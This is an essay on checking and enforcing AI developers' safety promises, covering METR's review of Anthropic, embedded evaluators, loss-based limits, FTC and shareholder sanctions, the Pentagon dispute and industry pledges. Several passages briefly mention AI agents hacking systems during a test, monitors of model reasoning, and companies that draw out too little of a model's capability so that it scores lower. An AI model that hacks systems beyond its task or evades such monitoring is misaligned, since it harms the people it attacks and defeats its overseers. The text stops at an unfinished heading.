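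*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, also gives reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more detailed information arrived, so a week-long review would have ended on one of the earlier views.

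In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, though it was less confident of this than before, Benzinga (2026) reported. METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to AP. This was the most important finding for anyone who relies on company reports. The understatement may not have been deliberate, but the pace of progress helped determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research, and the public could not have discovered the understatement without METR.

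### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, describe its access, and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss.

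Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence it used, but they cannot retrace its reasoning. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. This matters because the reviewers disagreed among themselves, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

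Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing, but thought it had made the right call.

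McCandlish's concern about giving rivals a roadmap is reasonable, because if a few techniques explain why Anthropic is moving twice as fast, publishing them could speed up every rival. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any evidence of rapid progress, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest. McCandlish is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps decide whether its risks are acceptable. A second reader with no stake in the company could examine the full report without publishing the techniques. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

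### Employee-like access, promised and granted

In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators who would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that such evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He also said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI then promised editorial independence and, as Outlook India reported, employee-level access.

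The companies' terms were less generous at first. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

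Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

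The new terms for METR are fairly close to what Amodei promised. The permission to redact is also narrower than in the review of AI acceleration, which McCandlish says began earlier and is separate from the embedded programme. The first substantial report under the new terms will show whether the "narrowly defined" permission limits redactions much in practice.

The access still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's design). Without customer data, an evaluator will find it harder to check how well safeguards stop misuse, and a company might keep an awkward discussion from evaluators by involving its lawyers. Other evaluators get far less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic calls these other partnerships early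 and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access later.

The team of six is also very small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He argues that six researchers will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and will leave some things unreviewed. He would still rather have them there than not, and regards the arrangement as a pilot. A small team can do useful work if it picks a few promises and checks them thoroughly, but the absence of findings about anything else should not reassure anyone.

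Some precautions that companies and evaluators have discussed would make embedded evaluators less effective. One is to have company employees observe the evaluators as they work, which would discourage staff from speaking frankly. METR has asked for private interviews. Another is to forbid evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but nobody could then compare two companies' conduct from the inside, and companies that will hold back only if their rivals do need that comparison. The White House accord calls for independent evaluation but does not settle how reviewers should work, and embedded evaluators, unlike treaty inspectors, depend on the company's permission for access.

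### How to confirm a six-week delay

Anthropic's claim to have moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January makes a good test of these methods. Outsiders cannot confirm either date, but Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That is a reasonable inference, but it does not establish why the date moved or what the company did with the time. To confirm the whole claim, an outsider would need:

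- **The original plan.** A schedule or a reservation of chips, dated before the decision, would show that November was a real target. Otherwise Anthropic could have planned on January all along.
- **Computing records.** Logs from every large cluster would have to show that neither this run nor a similar one under another name began early. A data centre's electricity use would not settle this, because serving customers uses power too.
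- **The reason.** A shortage of chips or a failed experiment could cause the same delay, so the outsider would need the internal messages from the time and private interviews with the people who were due to run the training.
- **The incident log.** La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one led to the delay. This is the hardest part to confirm, because it means showing that something did not happen.
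- **The use of the time.** Staff assignments and chip usage would show whether people really moved to safety work, or whether researchers used the spare chips for experiments that would make the next run faster.
- **The condition for starting.** A written standard, dated before the run begins, would let the outsider judge whether Anthropic started because the safeguards were ready or because it had waited long enough.

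Tests of a finished model would provide almost none of this. An audit could provide most of it afterwards, if the records survive and the company hands them over. An embedded evaluator is in the best position to provide it, though without access to the model's architecture it might struggle to recognise a disguised run. The evaluator could also publish a yes or no on each item, which would give rivals very little useful information, so the roadmap argument is much weaker here than it was for METR's review.

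Anthropic could make its 14-day rule easier to check than the delay by keeping a log of every research job that uses the new model. An evaluator could then sample the logged jobs and judge whether those labelled as safety work really are. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator judging which jobs count as safety work but does not describe anyone keeping or publishing such a log.

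### What a shared limit could measure

A limit that covers several companies needs a quantity they can all measure in the same way, whereas a single company can promise a date. Training compute would be convenient to measure, since chips are physical objects that companies already count, but METR's review suggests that this measure would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which did not come from faster compute growth. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

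Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in November 2026. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Developers then test it on held-out text, which it has not trained on. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i, its loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

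A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it does as well as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's model began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the numbers are low partly because the test text is OpenAI's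 own code, which is more predictable than most prose.

Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, which is his main argument for using loss. Someone has to think of a dangerous capability before writing a test for it, whereas loss may show that a model is becoming more capable in ways nobody has thought to test. Loss can also be used whether people or AI systems made the improvement. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a specific milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

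He concedes that the measure has weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and training data. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and near that minimum a small improvement may represent a large gain in intelligence. Loss also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies split text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. Developers could correct for this by calculating the loss per character. He still considers the measure useful. So does a METR employee he quotes, who was speaking personally and thought it a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

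Loss can barely change while models improve substantially. OpenAI's own graph shows that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, despite nearly three years of obvious progress. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

A limit on loss alone could therefore stop the wrong model. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 and then learns to reason step by step, while another has a loss of 0.87 and gets little further training. A limit at 0.88 would stop the second and allow the first, even if the first were much more capable. A company could also deliberately stay just above the limit and put all its effort into later training. But Pachocki had already admitted that loss doesn't capture gains from reasoning, and he proposed using other measurements as well.

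Measuring capabilities directly, as Amodei prefers, also has problems. One tool is a capability index of the kind METR used in its review. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that the index places models and benchmarks on one scale, so evaluators can estimate a model's score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Developers still need tests hard enough to distinguish the best models, and a company can lower a model's score by making little effort to bring out its abilities. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a limit fell inside that interval, a company and its evaluator could honestly disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

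A developer can track loss during pretraining, when stopping would save the rest of the cost, but it can measure a model's full capabilities only after the later training. A shared limit could therefore require a company to stop for review when either measure crosses a threshold. Embedded evaluators could make the results comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text and unpublished tasks. The companies would still have to agree on the thresholds. Pachocki gave no number for his first limit, and Amodei gave no values for his capability thresholds in his November essay.

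## Making a broken promise costly

If METR's staff at Anthropic discovered that researchers had used a new model to improve its successor on the fifth day of the 14-day wait, METR could publish the finding. But no AI law requires the wait, so any further penalty would have to come from laws that apply to every business, from the company's contracts, or from people who can withdraw their money, labour or approval.

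| Sanction | Who acts | What triggers it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | A misleading claim that matters to customers | An order to stop, with fines for breaking the order |
| Securities law | Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A false or incomplete statement that matters to investors | Compensation and fines |
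| Negligence and product liability | Injured people and companies | Carelessness or a defective product that causes harm | Damages |
| Contract | Customers, cloud providers and insurers | A breach of the terms, or a false statement in an application | Damages, termination or loss of cover |
| Government purchasing | The agency that buys | A dispute over terms, or a perceived security risk | Loss of contracts, or exclusion |
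| Staff action | Employees | Their own judgement | Refusal, resignation or a report to outsiders |
| Public rating | Independent graders | Evidence of weak practice | Embarrassment |

### Broken promises as deception

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. It presumes that explicit claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about safety.

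A secret breach of the 14-day rule would easily meet the first element. Materiality would be harder to prove, because a firm that buys a coding assistant may not care when Anthropic's own researchers started using the model. The FTC would have to rely on its presumptions or find customers, perhaps banks or hospitals, who chose Anthropic partly for its caution.

A company is much safer from a deception case if it announces a change before acting on it. The FTC has punished retroactive changes. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for renting out customers' details that it had promised to keep private and then rewriting its privacy policy. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. But Anthropic openly announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, and the change applied to future models, so a deception case would probably fail.

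The usual remedy is mild. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the FTC can order a company to stop and can seek civil penalties if the company violates a final order. A first deception therefore normally brings no fine. The Supreme Court weakened the agency further in 2021, in *AMG*. *The FTC's Punctuated Equilibrium* describes how the ruling ended the FTC's practice of going straight to federal court to recover money. The law firm Benesch notes that the agency can still ask a court to forbid future conduct, or pursue money by starting with its own administrative process.

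Facebook went through both stages. In 2012 it accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises and paid nothing, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. No frontier developer is known to be under a comparable order about its safety promises, so the FTC would have to start at the first stage.

The FTC may be about to start holding AI companies to their promises. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating both developers and the evaluator. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that they cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they also cover marketing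 materials, which would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that logs of the incidents showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. His remarks sound more like the basis for a case about harm than for one about broken promises.

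The probe could also make restraint harder to check. Some of the incidents became public because the companies disclosed them, and METR, which examined incidents at the companies' invitation, is under investigation. Other evaluators may hesitate to accept such an invitation, and a less candid developer may conclude that it was right to say nothing.

### Promises to investors

Anthropic gained a new group of potential plaintiffs when its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue over a materially false or incomplete statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover at most the offering price. For later statements,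 shareholders generally have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it.

Anthropic's documents name cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance among the risks of its technology, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. They also warn that the FTC investigation could be costly and force changes to the design of its models. Such warnings protect a company only while the danger they describe has not yet happened. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million. A developer would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned investors that someone might steal its model weights when it knew that someone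 already had.

Fear of such lawsuits can lead companies to disclose facts that they don't disclose under a voluntary policy. This is probably why the news that Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold came out in a share filing.

Securities law protects investors, though, and a broken safety promise may make them richer, leaving them no losses to recover. A company can also tell investors in advance that it may change its safety policy, which gives them little basis for complaint if it does.

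Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* prints Amodei's promise, made on the day of the listing, that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. This is a strong statement of intent, but it contains no date, test or number. A shareholder suing over the promise would have to prove that Anthropic's leaders lacked the confidence they claimed, and would need the leaders' private messages to do it.

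### Lawsuits after harm

Negligence law applies whether or not a company has promised anything. An injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Other developers' usual practices can be evidence of what is reasonable. Product liability can be easier to prove, because in many American states the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful.

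Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that ends in a hack, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The attack on Hugging Face would suit a negligence claim quite well because it had an identifiable victim, logs of what happened, and a company running the models itself.

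An engineered epidemic would be far harder to litigate. The victims would have to show that the criminal could not have succeeded without the company's model, when textbooks or a rival's model might have been enough. Even if they won, the company could pay no more than its assets and insurance covered. Beyond that limit, a disaster ten times as bad would cost it nothing extra, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst cases.

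A coalition of advocacy groups has filed a lawsuit before any such disaster, alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). American courts usually require plaintiffs to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen, which the coalition may struggle to do.

### Contracts, clouds and insurance

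A customer who relies on a safety promise can write it into the contract. A hospital might require its supplier to report any breach of the supplier's safety framework within ten days, and reserve the right to end the contract without penalty. The hospital would then not need to prove deception. Small customers can rarely negotiate such terms, and standard contracts usually limit how much the supplier has to pay.

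Cloud providers can take the more drastic step of cutting off the computing power a developer needs to train and serve its models. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, saying that Parler had broken its rules on violent content. Amazon and Google would find it harder to cut off Anthropic, because they would lose its payments for computing power and their stakes in the company would lose value.

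Insurers have less to gain from a developer's growth. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyberattack policy because the manufacturer had misdescribed its login security. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A frontier developer that exaggerated its safeguards on its insurance application could likewise lose its coverage just after an accident.

But insurers can refuse to cover AI risks. Late in 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect how a company manages it or to charge careful companies less, so it can't put pressure on developers to reduce that risk.

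### Staff and public ratings

Employees can penalise a company without going to court. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It had reason to worry that more people would leave and that recruiting would become harder, even though it could easily replace a dozen people.

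Staff do not always press for caution. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The board had never properly explained its reasons, so the employees were not rejecting safety. But they had a share sale pending at a very high price. At Anthropic, now worth about $2 trillion, many people who might resign over a broken promise also have fortunes that depend on the company's success.

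Reporting a breach can be risky, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary commitment may be legal. But California's law on frontier models protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Deceiving investors is illegal throughout the United States, and the SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Anthropic's listing makes reporting to the SEC more useful for its staff, because the company will describe its risks to investors every quarter.

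A low public rating has no legal effect. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index, also from the Future of Life Institute, in which independent experts grade developers on published evidence and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people, which they continued to build. A rating may still influence a recruit or a corporate buyer choosing between two suppliers, and unlike a deception case, it can embarrass a company that has promised nothing.

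### Why companies may promise less

Suppose one developer adopts Anthropic's 14-day rule but waits only 12 days, while another makes no promise and uses its new model to work on the successor from the first day. The second developer has taken the greater risk, but only the first could face action from the FTC or from shareholders who relied on the promise. The first developer's lawyers will probably advise it to make a vaguer promise next time, such as to wait "an appropriate period".

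The legal tests also make vague promises safer than specific ones. The FTC generally does not act against exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously, or against opinions that a company honestly holds. A company therefore takes almost no legal risk by saying "we take safety extremely seriously", but if it says "we will test every model every three months", the test dates can prove the statement false. A detailed safety framework might even be used against the company that wrote it in a negligence suit, because the injured party can cite it to show that the company knew of a precaution it failed to take.

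Sanctions for causing harm do not have this drawback, because a developer that promised nothing is as liable as one that made a promise. But they come after the harm, and a promise to keep weights secure matters most before anyone steals them.

Companies would risk less by making promises if the penalty for breaking one depended on whether they hid the breach. If Anthropic had been fined for the late round of tests it admitted to in 2024, every developer would have learned to leave testing intervals out of its promises. A company that promptly reports, explains and repairs its own lapse should face little more than criticism, while one that hides a lapse should face the full penalty. The FTC has the discretion to do this but has not said it will.

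With legislation, regulators could also require every developer to say what it does, so that silence would no longer be the safe choice. Until then, customers and raters can help by treating a vague promise as a bad sign.

### Punishing a company for keeping its limits

Governments are large customers and could use their purchases to reward careful developers. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, did nearly the opposite. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

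The Department had been using Claude since 2024. Claude's terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only these written terms to rely on, since it could not see what the Department did with the model or switch it off. The Department did not object to the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

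That autumn the Department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage and subversion. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

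Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The Department made its formal determination on 3 March. A day later one of its under secretaries wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on the draft contract.

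More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company feared that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic was not the kind of "adversary" covered by the statute in her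 case, one who might sabotage or subvert a system.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

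The statute in that case is broader, covering the risk that any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not think this required a bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

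The Department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department. The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As far as was publicly known, the court had not decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

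The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit's majority attributed them to the company's refusal to accept the contract term. If the majority is right, a company that sets limits can't protect itself by keeping quiet, because the limit itself brings the designation. Lin's ruling is more favourable to Anthropic but would not help a company keep its sales either. She protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and its right to a fair procedure, but said the Department could choose another supplier.

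Despite its insults, the Department has a reasonable argument. Soldiers need to know that a system will work when they use it, and elected governments have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country fights. But ending the contract would have met both concerns, and Anthropic had offered to make that easy. The majority replied that the Department was entitled to prefer a clean break to a slow review of every system that used Claude, and that cancelling the contract on the same security grounds would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much.

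Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforces a restriction it dislikes, even if the restriction is lawful. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in support of a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they told the court no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Department dislikes puts it at risk of a designation.

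So far the punishment has not crippled Anthropic. The injunction has limited the damage since late March, and the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might well have given in. The same administration's June order against Fable 5 showed that a company cannot simply please the state by restraining itself less.

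### The price of an early release

The likely penalty for a broken promise can be compared with what a company might gain by breaking it. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size promises to finish a set of safety tests before releasing a model, but then releases it six weeks early without finishing them.

Revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months comes to about $122 million a day, or $5.1 billion in six weeks. If the new model raises revenue by 10 per cent during those six weeks, the company gains about $511 million before costs. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out later revenue from customers who stay for years because the company released its model first, which could be worth much more.

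Let F be the penalty and q the chance that the company ends up paying it. The penalty cancels the gain only if

q × F ≥ $511 million.

| Possible penalty | F | Value of q at which it cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| First FTC order | No fine | None |
| Violation of an existing FTC order, counted by the day | $2.2 million | None |
| Shareholder settlement as large as Alphabet's | $350 million | None |
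| FTC penalty as large as Facebook's | $5 billion | About 10 per cent |

The daily figure uses the maximum FTC penalty in 2025, $53,088 per violation, over 42 days. The agency can ask for far more if it counts every misled customer as a violation, and Facebook paid so much because it had so many users. But a developer with no earlier order against it is in the first row. If it sees only a one-in-twenty chance of being caught and made to pay, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it.

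The FTC would also face an opponent with far more money. The FTC (2025) told Congress that its budget for that year was $425.7 million. Anthropic now takes in that much every three and a half days.

The stock market could impose a larger cost than any regulator. With Anthropic valued at $2 trillion, a 1 per cent fall in its share price would cost its shareholders, including its founders and many of its staff, $20 billion, about 40 times the gain from the early release. But the shares would fall only if investors thought the breach was bad for business, and they might welcome the model's release. Facebook's shares rose when news of its $5 billion penalty came out.

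In this example, the company would probably profit from breaking its promise unless doing so led to a disaster or frightened its investors. When Anthropic kept its two limits on military use during its dispute with the Pentagon, it feared losing billions of dollars in a single year. Even $2 billion would be about four times what the imaginary developer would gain by breaking its promise.

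## Bringing rivals into the same restraint

A company that holds back alone may lose business to a rival, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so it has good reason to want its rivals to hold back too. To arrange this, companies have signed joint pledges in front of governments, and since the summer of 2026 some have talked about limiting the pace of AI development among themselves. The pledges are easy to sign, but it is hard to check whether companies keep them. An agreement on pace would restrain companies more, but it may be illegal in the United States.

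### Three pledges to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers with outside help, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company behind the frontier could have signed it without having to do anything. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

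The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments arranged, went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025 and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, a commitment that neither White House pledge contains.

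But each company sets its own thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed, yet ten months after the deadline METR found only twelve companies with a framework, and not all of those had said when they would stop development. Anthropic's current policy, which lets it go ahead in some cases because rivals are doing so, is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. The commitments did not give anyone the job of deciding whether a company's policy is consistent with them.

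The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text, according to reports that Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed. They agreed to set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

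1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from both the internal team and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

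In one respect this is better than the 2023 pledge, which concentrated on making products safe before release. The Accord's controls should apply to internal tests, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during one. But a company could build all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it can.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, after its AI task force had met the companies, the White House announced some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is due to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to a board review is softer, since each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according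 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before they have to write the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, although they have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on standards, two companies could pass quite different audits, and neither would learn much about whether the other was restraining itself.

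| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, mostly American | 20 companies, including some from Asia and the Middle East | 6 American companies |
| Main duties | Test models, protect weights, share and publish information about risks | Publish a framework with thresholds, and stop if the company cannot stay below them | Build four layers of control |
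| Deadlines | None | Frameworks by February 2025 | First steps by 31 December 2026, and standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Verification | None | Whatever the company publishes | An external auditor whom the company hires |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the Accord as settling the matter. Amodei signed it but called it only a start. The new dates do give the FTC something definite to check if a company falsely claims to have met them, which a promise of good conduct would not.

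### How well companies kept the 2023 pledge

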